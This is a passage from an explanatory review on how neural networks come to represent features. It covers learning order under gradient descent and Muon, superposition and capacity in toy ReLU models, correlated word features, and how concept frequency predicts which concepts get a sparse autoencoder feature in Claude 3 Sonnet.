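dw/dt = λ(1 − w).

For the two neighbouring points with a correlation of 0.9, the sum has a variance of 1.9 and the difference has a variance of 0.1. At time 1, the weight w is 0.85 for the sum and about 0.10 for the difference. Sensitivity is the square of the weight, so the network is about 80 times as sensitive to the sum. At time 50, both weights are above 0.99 and the bias towards the sum has gone.

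When the task is to predict labels instead, how fast the network learns a feature depends on how well the feature correlates with the labels and how much it varies in the input. To separate frequency from usefulness, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to report the angle of striped images, with some angles up to three times as common as others. They deleted more of the labels for the common angles, so that the whole training set held equal information about every angle's label. The network still became more sensitive to the common angles. However, they stress that the network won't learn a feature that has no information about the labels, no matter how common it is.

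The linear mathematics can't predict exactly which features a nonlinear network will learn first. It also assumes small initial weights, so that training creates new features instead of mostly reweighting random ones.

### Efficiency without a resource limit

These networks represent common values more precisely even though they have capacity to spare. This extra precision was supposed to show that a system was economising on capacity, but limited time to learn can also produce it. Finding it in a network or an animal is therefore not enough to establish that capacity is scarce.

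Longer training can help tell the two explanations apart, because a bias caused by scarce capacity should persist, whereas one caused by slow learning should fade once the network has had time to learn everything. In *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) criticised the earlier study on this basis, since its efficient code flattens out when an unconstrained network fully converges. Their own network had to compress each image of a grating into only five numbers, and it became most precise at the most common orientations.

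The criticism is correct for networks that reproduce their input, as the two-point example shows, but it is weaker for image classifiers. In Henderson and Serences's networks, the bias was strongest about a quarter of the way through training and then declined, as the learning explanation predicts, but it was still clear when accuracy levelled off. Once a classifier can recognise the objects, it gains little from refining its response to rare angles.

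The two explanations favour the same features when the hidden layer is narrow. Saxe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a linear network with room for only N patterns ends up representing only the N strongest. Strength then determines both which features the network learns and in what order.

A feature's variance depends on both how often it appears and how intense it is. If a feature is simply on or off and is present in a fraction p of images, its variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 per cent and is the same at 1 per cent as at 99 per cent. This agrees well with efficient coding, because a feature that is nearly always present carries little information. But doubling a feature's contrast quadruples its variance, so gradient descent learns it sooner, even though a noiseless input carries no more information than before. In the two-point example, gradient descent favours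 the sum of the two values, while the retina's whitening filter in bright light amplifies their difference. Learning order therefore reproduces only some of the codes that can count as efficient.

The training method can remove the ordering. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon rescales each update so that all its directions have equal size. In a simplified version of Muon, learning time is proportional to the square root of a pattern's strength, so a pattern four times as strong as another takes twice as long to learn fully. With ordinary gradient descent, it would take a quarter as long as the weaker one.

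They then trained nonlinear networks on images of handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct label. On test images where the two clues conflicted, the network trained by gradient descent mostly followed the digit's shape and the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel, although both had the same training data. When the researchers made the pixel brighter but no more frequent, gradient descent lost its advantage on images with no pixel clue.

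In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found that this contrast depends on batch size, the number of examples used to calculate each update. Small batches make the updates noisy, and the noise often reverses the update for a weak pattern but rarely for a strong one. On average, the strong pattern therefore grows faster and the ordering returns. In their experiments, vision and language models trained with smaller batches also had lower-dimensional representations. Someone forecasting a network's features from its data would therefore need to know how it was trained, which was not among the four things the theory originally required.

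A resource limit may still be part of the explanation. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and of the data given that rule. A complicated feature takes many bits to describe, so it shortens the total only if there is enough data for it to save more bits than that. When the researchers supplied more data on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. On this account the limited resource is data, so a network could have many spare units and still not have enough data to learn a complex feature.

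### Features learned without labels

In the experiments on orientation and hue, the researchers chose which quantities to study, and the theory predicted only how precisely the network would represent them. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tried to derive the features themselves, including ones more complex than edges, from the statistics of photographs.

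Their network has 11 layers and learns without labels or a task. Each layer first applies nine fixed filters to every channel of its input, where a channel is a map of how strongly one feature is present at each location. Eight of the filters respond to edges at different orientations, and the ninth keeps only coarse structure. The layer records the strength of each edge response but discards its phase. It then computes the principal components of the results across the training images and keeps the first few as its output channels. The first layer turns the three colour channels of a photograph into 27. The second expands those to 243 and keeps 64. Discarding the phase makes each layer nonlinear, so stacking layers can achieve more than a single layer, which would not be true if every step were linear.

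After training on 10,000 photographs, the early layers responded to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and objects. To test whether people could recognise these features, the researchers took the 50 highest-variance channels in the last layer and found the photographs that produced each channel's highest and lowest values. Participants saw 24 photographs from one extreme and chose which of two other sets of 24 belonged with them, so guessing would be right half the time.

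| Version of the network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| Principal components in the last layer only | 60% |
| Principal components in every layer | 87% |
| Trained with labels on one million images | 96% |

The network came close to the supervised one with a hundredth of the images. But the untrained version already scored 18 points above chance, and the trained one 37, so the fixed filters and the architecture account for about half the effect. Compressing only the last layer gave a low score, which suggests that compression makes features recognisable only when the layers below have also adapted to natural images.

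Participants also responded faster to the channels with more variance. The correlation between reaction time and a channel's rank was 0.37, in the direction the theory predicts, but this leaves most of the variation in speed unexplained. The choice task is an easy test for a concept to pass, because someone can sort photographs correctly by noticing that one set is greener. The result also provides no evidence about more unusual inputs, such as adversarial images designed to fool a network.

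Passi and colleagues then used the network's activity to predict brain scans of eight people looking at natural photographs. They compared networks trained only with labels with *hybrid* networks, which learned principal components first and labels afterwards. With 1,000 training images, one for each category, the hybrid networks predicted activity in the higher visual areas considerably better. With 10,000 images, they no longer had an advantage. Efficient coding seems to have helped the network learn, from few images, features that label training alone also produces with more images. This fits the work on learning order, since gradient descent favours high-variance directions anyway.

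The early layers needed little training with labels. When the researchers froze the first five layers after the unsupervised stage and trained only the rest to classify objects, accuracy fell only slightly, whereas freezing five random layers reduced it a great deal. Labels were still necessary for good classification, and from the sixth layer on they improved the predictions of brain activity.

Efficient coding did not predict the edges, because Passi and colleagues built the edge filters in. They also chose to maximise variance, as principal component analysis does, although that method had failed to reproduce the simple cells of the visual cortex and sparse coding had succeeded. They argue that higher vision faces a different problem, estimating complex features from few examples, and that resources should then go to whatever varies most. This is reasonable, but it means that the objective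 changes from one stage of vision to the next, and anyone using the theory to predict a network's concepts would have to know where it changes.

One advantage of the method for forecasting is that principal components have a single best solution, so anyone with the photographs and the fixed filters could calculate the features before training a classifier. The classifier may not learn the same ones, however, since two networks can both have recognisable features without sharing them. The two sets of features are most likely to differ where a useful distinction accounts for little of the variance. For example, two similar breeds of dog may differ only in the shape of their ears, which barely affects the statistics of a large collection of photographs. A network that keeps only the largest components could easily discard that difference, even though a classifier would need it to name the breed.

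## Small networks with more features than dimensions

Nobody has a complete list of the properties that a network could have learned from ImageNet, so predictions about which ones it discarded are hard to check. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features. Each input to their small networks was a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network had to pass the list through a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then rebuild it. Comparing the output with the input shows which features survived.

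The network turns an input x into

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a table of weights, and its column wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer. To read feature i back, the network measures how far the layer's activity points along wᵢ and adds a constant bᵢ, called a bias. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Training minimises the average of

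Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i. They also chose the sparsity, which is the probability that a feature is absent from an input.

This set-up specifies everything an efficient coding prediction needs. The sparsity supplies the input statistics, the importances define what is useful, the layer's width sets the resource limit, and the formula for x′ fixes the kind of code.

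### Two features in one dimension

Without the ReLU, the network is linear and keeps only the most important features, one per dimension. With the ReLU, the network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the layer has one dimension and the input has two features, each on or off. The network can represent the first by +1 and the second by −1. If only one feature is on, the sign shows which, and the ReLU changes the other feature's output from negative to zero. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel and the network outputs zero for both.

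Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate when it is worthwhile for two features to share one dimension. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, sharing gives an average squared error of 2p². Keeping one feature and outputting zero for the other gives an error of p. When p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing gives a tenth of the error. A purely linear readout would leave half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features were.

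If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a lower importance I, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p². Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I). For example, the network should represent a feature a tenth as important as the other if both are on less than about 9 per cent of the time, and otherwise drop it. Whether a feature is predicted to be represented thus depends on both frequency and importance.

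Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, ten at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. As these varied, the second feature switched abruptly between being absent, sharing the dimension with the first, and having the dimension to itself. The switches happened roughly where a similar calculation had placed them. But that calculation compared only three candidate solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without biases exactly and found a fourth solution, in which the network gives both features similar weights of the same sign and so blends them into one. This can happen when both features are common and important.

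### From two features to five

Elhage and colleagues call the representation of more features than dimensions *superposition*. Their best-known example has five features of differing importance and a layer with two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found three arrangements as they made the features sparser:

| Sparsity | What the network represents |
|---|---|
| Features always present | The two most important, at right angles; it drops the other three |
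| Absent from 80% of inputs | The four most important, in two opposite pairs; it drops the fifth |
| Absent from 90% of inputs | All five, as the corners of a pentagon |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the directions have length 1, its reading is 1. The readings for its two neighbours are 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and those for the remaining two are −0.81. These unwanted readings are called *interference*. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a negative bias can cancel the small positive ones. The bias also weakens the true signal, so the network's directions are longer to compensate.

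Frequency has a similar effect to importance. When all five features were equally important and each was present in 5 per cent of inputs, the network arranged them in a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common pushed the others away from it. Making it rarer brought them closer, and when it was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

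### Dividing up the capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, described these outcomes as the division of a fixed budget. They defined the *capacity* of feature i, the fraction of a dimension that it occupies, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The sum covers every feature, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the network drops has a capacity of 0. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4 and the five capacities add up to 2. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The total is 2 in all three rows of the table, and it cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

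At the network's best solution, a little more capacity would lower the error by the same amount, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. Otherwise, the network could lower its error by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a whole dimension if a little more capacity would still lower the error by more than λ when the feature almost has one. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would lower the error by less than λ.

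Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the last. If returns increase, giving one feature a whole dimension is better than giving two features half each, so every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network with a different task. It had to calculate Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using squares instead of ReLUs. They assumed independent features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. What matters then is the features' kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare, large values. For k above 3, the best capacity is

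Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3),

or the nearest limit if this falls below 0 or above 1. The value of λ is the one that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. If a feature is zero most of the time and evenly spread over a range otherwise, k is 9/(5p), where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it. Sharing therefore requires p to be below 0.6.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions for four features with importances of 16, 5, 5 and 1, each present a fifth of the time. Here k is 9 and λ is 8. The first feature gets a whole dimension, the next two get half a dimension each, and the last gets nothing. If the features are present only a twentieth of the time, k is 36 and the last feature gets a capacity of about 0.05, taken from the two features with importance 5. In the original example, a third dimension would go entirely to those same two features.

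Someone who knows the frequencies, the importances and the width can work out before training which features a network will represent, which is the kind of forecast efficient coding theory ought to provide. But the answer changes with the architecture. When Scherlis and colleagues put six features into three dimensions in the ReLU network, a feature could keep sharing dimensions with others even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Capacity still goes where it reduces error most, but that does not always give the most important features a dimension each.

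Which features a small network represents also depends on training settings such as *weight decay*, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that small networks with weight decay kept mainly the most frequent features, and that the total frequency of the missing features accounted well for the networks' error. When the penalty was reversed to favour large weights, the networks represented every feature, so their remaining error had to come from another source, such as interference. Shi and colleagues note that the error of open language models falls with width roughly as it does in the second case, though the comparison treats each word or word fragment as a feature and examines only the output layer. If large models resemble the second case, nearly every word will have some direction, so it is more useful to predict how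 cleanly the network represents a word than whether it does.

Capacity does not measure how cleanly a feature can be recovered. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, each with a capacity of two-thirds. The ReLU network recovers any one of them perfectly when it appears alone. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions add up to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

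### Words that occur together

Most of these calculations assume independent features, but some words tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas". Elhage and colleagues had looked briefly at correlated features and found that a network represents them at right angles if it has enough room, and places them close together when it has less. If there is too little room for both, the network represents only their sum, which is a single feature blending two that the researchers had listed separately.

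Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested the same kind of ReLU network on real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the network on about 1.6 million such lists and weighted errors on all words equally.

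The reading for word i, before the ReLU, has three parts:

‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other words and ‖wᵢ‖² is the squared length of wᵢ. The middle part is the interference. With independent features it is noise, which the network has to filter out. With correlated features it can be evidence, because the other words in a passage help to show whether word i is there. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

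For the two neighbouring image points with a correlation of 0.9, a network with one dimension and no ReLU keeps their sum, so w₁ and w₂ are both 1/√2. Its estimate of the first point is then half the first point's brightness plus half the second's. The second term is interference, but including it reduces the squared error from 25 per cent of the variance to 5 per cent. On this view, principal component analysis is a form of superposition.

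Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. To recover features by filtering, the network needs a direction with a squared length of about 1 for each feature, so the squared weights add up to about d, the number of features. Projecting the data onto m principal components, where m is the number of dimensions, needs a total of exactly m. The totals for filtering and projection are 2 and 1 in the two-point example, and about 10,000 and 200 for 10,000 words in a layer of 200 dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours projection, as long as a few components capture most of the data. Independent features don't allow this reduction in weights, which is probably why networks with weight decay dropped the rarer ones in the earlier experiments.

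Prieto and colleagues demonstrated the switch between the two methods with 12 artificial features correlated in a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as principal component analysis would. Between six and ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs and filtered out the interference. With 12 dimensions, it gave each feature its own dimension, and the circle disappeared.

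### Clusters, months and the Beatles

The networks trained on Wikipedia grouped words by meaning. With 200 dimensions, verbs, personal names and sports terms formed separate clusters, and the science cluster had smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay. The networks learned these groups only from patterns of word occurrence, which gives some support to the idea that a learner with limited capacity will arrive at categories people recognise.

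However, a word can be in the right cluster even if the network represents it badly. Words still clustered by meaning when the network's output explained less than 30 per cent of their variance. The network could place a word among the chemistry terms, for example, even though its output didn't reliably show whether that word was in the passage. Finding "harm" next to "injury" in a larger model would therefore be weak evidence that the model can distinguish the two.

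The months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the principal components of the month words, calculated directly from the text, form the same circle (a later section derives this shape from co-occurrence). A linear readout explained 98 per cent of the months' variance, although no two months were at right angles. "Christmas" lay near December and "summer" near the summer months. When December appears in a passage, it raises the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months appear, their contributions nearly cancel, which is correct because a full list of months is not evidence of Christmas.

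This prediction about arrangement also depends on width. As the researchers widened the layer, the months moved towards right angles and no longer formed a circle, while the Roman numerals I to X kept an ordered pattern. A circle can also form without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues found one in a network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), where no two numbers were correlated in the data. The network represented the sine and cosine of an angle because the task required them.

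Constructive interference makes it harder to say whether a network represents a concept. When a passage contained only the word "Beatles", the network's output for that word was weak. In ordinary passages, however, that output explained more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" appeared, because related words, such as the band members' surnames, increased it. The ReLU and a negative bias prevented most false positives when those related words appeared without "Beatles". Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles". By the capacity rule, the word has a small share of the layer, but the network has learned something closer to "a passage about the Beatles" than to the word itself.

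In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that threshold. More than half of the vocabulary fell into neither group, presumably because the network reconstructed those words too poorly. Frequency was a good guide to which words a linear readout could recover, as the theory would predict. For the rest, the outcome depends on which other words they appear with, and Prieto and colleagues do not yet have a full mathematical account of when a network will use projection or filtering.

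### Features nobody has listed

All these predictions start from a list of features. Elhage and colleagues invented theirs, and Prieto and colleagues used a vocabulary. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a vocabulary is a poor substitute. Counting the word "harm" in the training text is easy, but it misses the many passages that describe harm without using the word. To count those, a forecaster would first have to think of harm as a candidate concept and then label the text for it.

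The importance of each feature in a language model is also unknown. The model's training error measures only how well it predicts text, so a feature is important to the extent that it improves those predictions. How much it improves them depends on what else the model represents. If the model already has features for December and for presents, a separate feature for Christmas improves predictions less. Importance is difficult to calculate without the trained model, whereas in the small networks the researchers set it themselves.

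Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature. They preferred to define it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this was slightly circular. The circularity is a serious problem for forecasting, because one would have to train the larger network to find the candidate features for the smaller one. Researchers studying a large model such as Claude 3 Sonnet have instead estimated the features from its activations and then checked which concepts had one.

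## Which concepts had a feature of their own in Claude 3 Sonnet

The most direct test of which concepts get a feature is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The paper looked for several hundred concepts among millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model, and found that a concept's frequency in text was a good predictor of whether it had a feature. But the paper estimated the features with a sparse autoencoder, which is itself a kind of efficient code, so the result could be due to the autoencoder rather than the model.

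### A dictionary for activations

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned list, the *dictionary*. Let x be the activations in one layer as the model reads a token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder approximates them by

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this token and b is a constant. To get each strength, it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the average of

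‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The autoencoder's training objective is nearly the same as the one Olshausen and Field used to learn edge filters, a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, but it is applied to a model's activations instead of image patches. The main difference in method is that their program searched for the best activities for each patch, while an autoencoder computes them in one pass.

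Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and together these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Some features were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Dead features made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary and 65 per cent of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features.

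### The frequency threshold

The researchers picked 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept had an unambiguous one-word name, and the names ranged from common to very rare. The researchers gave Claude a short phrase naming each concept and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what activates each feature, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept or some part of it. By this fairly strict standard, an explanation that gave the physicist Richard Feynman as one example of a mid-century physicist would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

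Common elements almost always had a feature and rare ones almost never did. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50 per cent likely to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of live features. This threshold was similar for all four categories. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live features made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

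| Features in dictionary | Live features | One over live features, as mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33.6 million | 12 million | 83 |

A vegetable whose name appears about 80 times in a billion tokens had roughly an even chance of having its own feature in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues expect that a dictionary would need about a billion live features, 83 times as many as their largest, to have one for a concept that appears only once in a billion tokens. They also expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it would be nearly 7,000 times higher.

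This rule predicts whether a concept has a feature, which has been the hardest kind of prediction to make with efficient coding theory. Templeton and colleagues found the rule after looking at the data, but anyone can now apply it to a new concept before searching for its feature. They tested it only on concrete things with one-word names, and even those were hard to count. For example, a text search for the element lead also finds the verb.

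Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. Claude must represent the others in some way that the dictionary missed, so a missing feature is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. The other boroughs may have directions of their own, or Claude may identify them by combining broader features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out. Combining features lets a model represent many concepts with few features, since 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs.

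### Frequency in whose training data?

Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text very similar to Claude's training text, so they could not tell whether a concept needs to be common in Claude's training text, the autoencoders', or both to have a feature of its own.

The rule can be derived from the autoencoder alone. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) assumes that each feature is either off or on at strength 1, and that the features' directions are at right angles to each other. If the dictionary lacks a feature, the loss is 1 whenever that feature is on. If the dictionary includes it, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is only the activity penalty, λ. Including a feature that is on for a fraction pᵢ of tokens therefore saves pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best dictionary of N entries contains the N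 most common features.

This derivation does not depend on how the model learned its features. Even if Claude represented ten million concepts equally clearly, a dictionary of one million features would still contain the most common ones. Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. The rarest concept in a dictionary of N features would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N, as they found, but this does not explain why the constant of proportionality is close to one.

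Claude's own training can still affect which concepts get a feature by changing how strongly Claude represents them. Leaving out a strongly represented concept adds more squared error, so a rare concept that is strongly represented could get a feature before a common one that is weakly represented.

Other researchers have separated the effects of the two sets of training data by keeping the model fixed and changing the text used to train the autoencoder. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports experiments on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model in which earlier work had found a direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. An autoencoder trained on web text had no good match for this direction. One trained on conversations with chatbots reconstructed it from far fewer features.

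Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, did something similar with physics. They started from an existing dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma 2B model and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens of web text chosen for its similarity to a small sample of physics papers. The new dictionary covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than one trained further on general web text, without being any larger. *Domain specific SAEs* also reports that specialised autoencoders found features that are rare in ordinary web text. Human raters who did not know which method had produced the features judged these better.

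In all these cases the model already had the information, and the autoencoder's data determined whether it showed up as a feature. The frequency threshold in Claude is therefore at least partly a property of the autoencoder. To find the model's own threshold, researchers would need to train several models on text with different concept frequencies and study them all with the same autoencoder data.

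### Features that fill a surface

Michaud and colleagues' derivation assumes that each feature needs only one dictionary entry. But the values of some features may be spread over a curve or surface, like the circle of months in the Wikipedia networks. When the researchers trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of entries, each covering a shorter arc. A dictionary might therefore add more entries for a common feature of this kind instead of entries for rarer concepts.

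To calculate how bad this could get, they assumed that the frequency of the ith feature falls as 1/i^(1+α) and that the loss on a surface falls as 1/n^β when n dictionary entries are used for it. If β is smaller than α, the number of distinct features in a dictionary of N entries grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many entries give about six times as many features. In a simulation with one such surface, a dictionary with 100 million entries covered only 3 million features.

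Michaud and colleagues leave open whether dictionaries lose entries to surfaces in real models. It depends on the shape of the surface, and extra entries soon stopped helping when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. The results from Claude are some evidence against a severe loss, because that would have pushed the threshold further above one over the number of live features as the dictionaries grew.

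### Splitting and stable features

Which concepts have a feature also depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. The larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, checked whether 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the smallest dictionary had counterparts in its list for the largest. Only seven did. "Betrayal" and "mentions of harm and abuse" were among those without one. The critic later accepted that Anthropic's lists may have been incomplete, so some of the missing counterparts could well exist.

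Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that splitting is a temporary effect of dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They assume that a model builds every representation by adding up at most K features, called atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that if the model uses a rich enough variety of combinations, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly needs at least 2K features for some input.

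They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms recovers any atom whose frequency is large enough compared with the total frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common, where m is the size of the dictionary. As in Claude, dictionaries recover common features first. But the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the ith atom falls as 1/i^1.5, the number of atoms that a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only as the cube root of its size, so making it 1,000 times as large guarantees only ten times as many. In simulations the dictionaries recovered far more.

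Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a family of three atoms: "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one entry for the family, the best choice is a direction active for every pet. With two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single entry is active for every pet. With three, each atom can have its own entry, so the general "pet" feature returns.

They found this pattern in an *embedding model*, which turns a whole text into a single list of numbers. A feature for strings beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features per text, so splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on how many features can be active. They think Anthropic's penalty was also too high. If so, San Francisco's eleven features partly reflect the choice of λ.

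Many features did reappear in dictionaries of different sizes. In two embedding models, about 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match, meaning a direction within about 46 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.7), in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal components. Sparse features therefore depend less on the choice of text than principal components do, but a large share still change with it.

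Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded earlier that autoencoder features are neither complete nor atomic. Peng and colleagues' theory allows for this because it treats the entries of small dictionaries as mixtures of atoms. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the activations inside a language model as it predicts text.

### The same data, a different start

Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B that differed only in these starting weights. Each had 131,000 features, and they shared about 30 per cent of them. If an autoencoder has no feature for a concept, training it again from different weights might produce one.

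Later studies used other settings and found more agreement between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, paired the features from separate runs on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, and found an average cosine of about 0.80. They used *TopK* autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features on each token, and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. Common features were more consistent, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for features active fewer than about two times per million tokens.

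Song and colleagues also measured how a dictionary divides its entries, using artificial data with ten groups of 80 features each. The number of entries a group received was proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many entries. Every group had the same number of true features, so the imbalance came from training the dictionary. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's calculation for nerve cells, a value twice as common gets only twice as many cells.

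Frequency is a weaker guide for individual features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) called a feature stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. They then checked how often various measures ranked a stable feature above an unstable one. Frequency did so 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 82 per cent for a measure of how closely a feature's neighbours in the dictionary surround it. They had expected crowded features to be less stable.

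The share of stable features also depended heavily on k, the number of features that could be active on a token. It was 64 per cent when k was 64, 56 per cent when k was 128, and 3 per cent when k was 256.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Most features appeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

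The unstable features from different runs still lay in much the same region of the activation space. Similarly, positions on a map can be described using north and east or using north-east and north-west, because both pairs of directions cover the same plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about concepts with several dimensions, for which many sets of directions are equally valid.

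The stable features are the best target for a forecaster because they account for most of what the dictionary contributes to the model's predictions. But agreement between runs shows only that a feature does not depend on the random start. All the runs use the same objective and text, so any bias from either would appear in every run.

### What the tool contributes

Requiring features to be sparse accounts for some of their readability. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study in which Brian Murphy and others analysed word statistics with a method related to principal components and with a sparse code. The two predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but on a test of whether people could make sense of individual features, precision was 46 per cent for the first method and 92 per cent for the sparse code.

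Features can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Thomas Heap and others, who trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and still got features with plausible explanations. Because the models were untrained, those features must reflect the text and the autoencoder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* notes that there is still no clear theory of what properties a concept needs for an autoencoder to extract it.

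Some of Claude's features cannot have come from the autoencoders alone. Templeton and colleagues trained them only on text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. Claude itself must have linked the pictures to the name.

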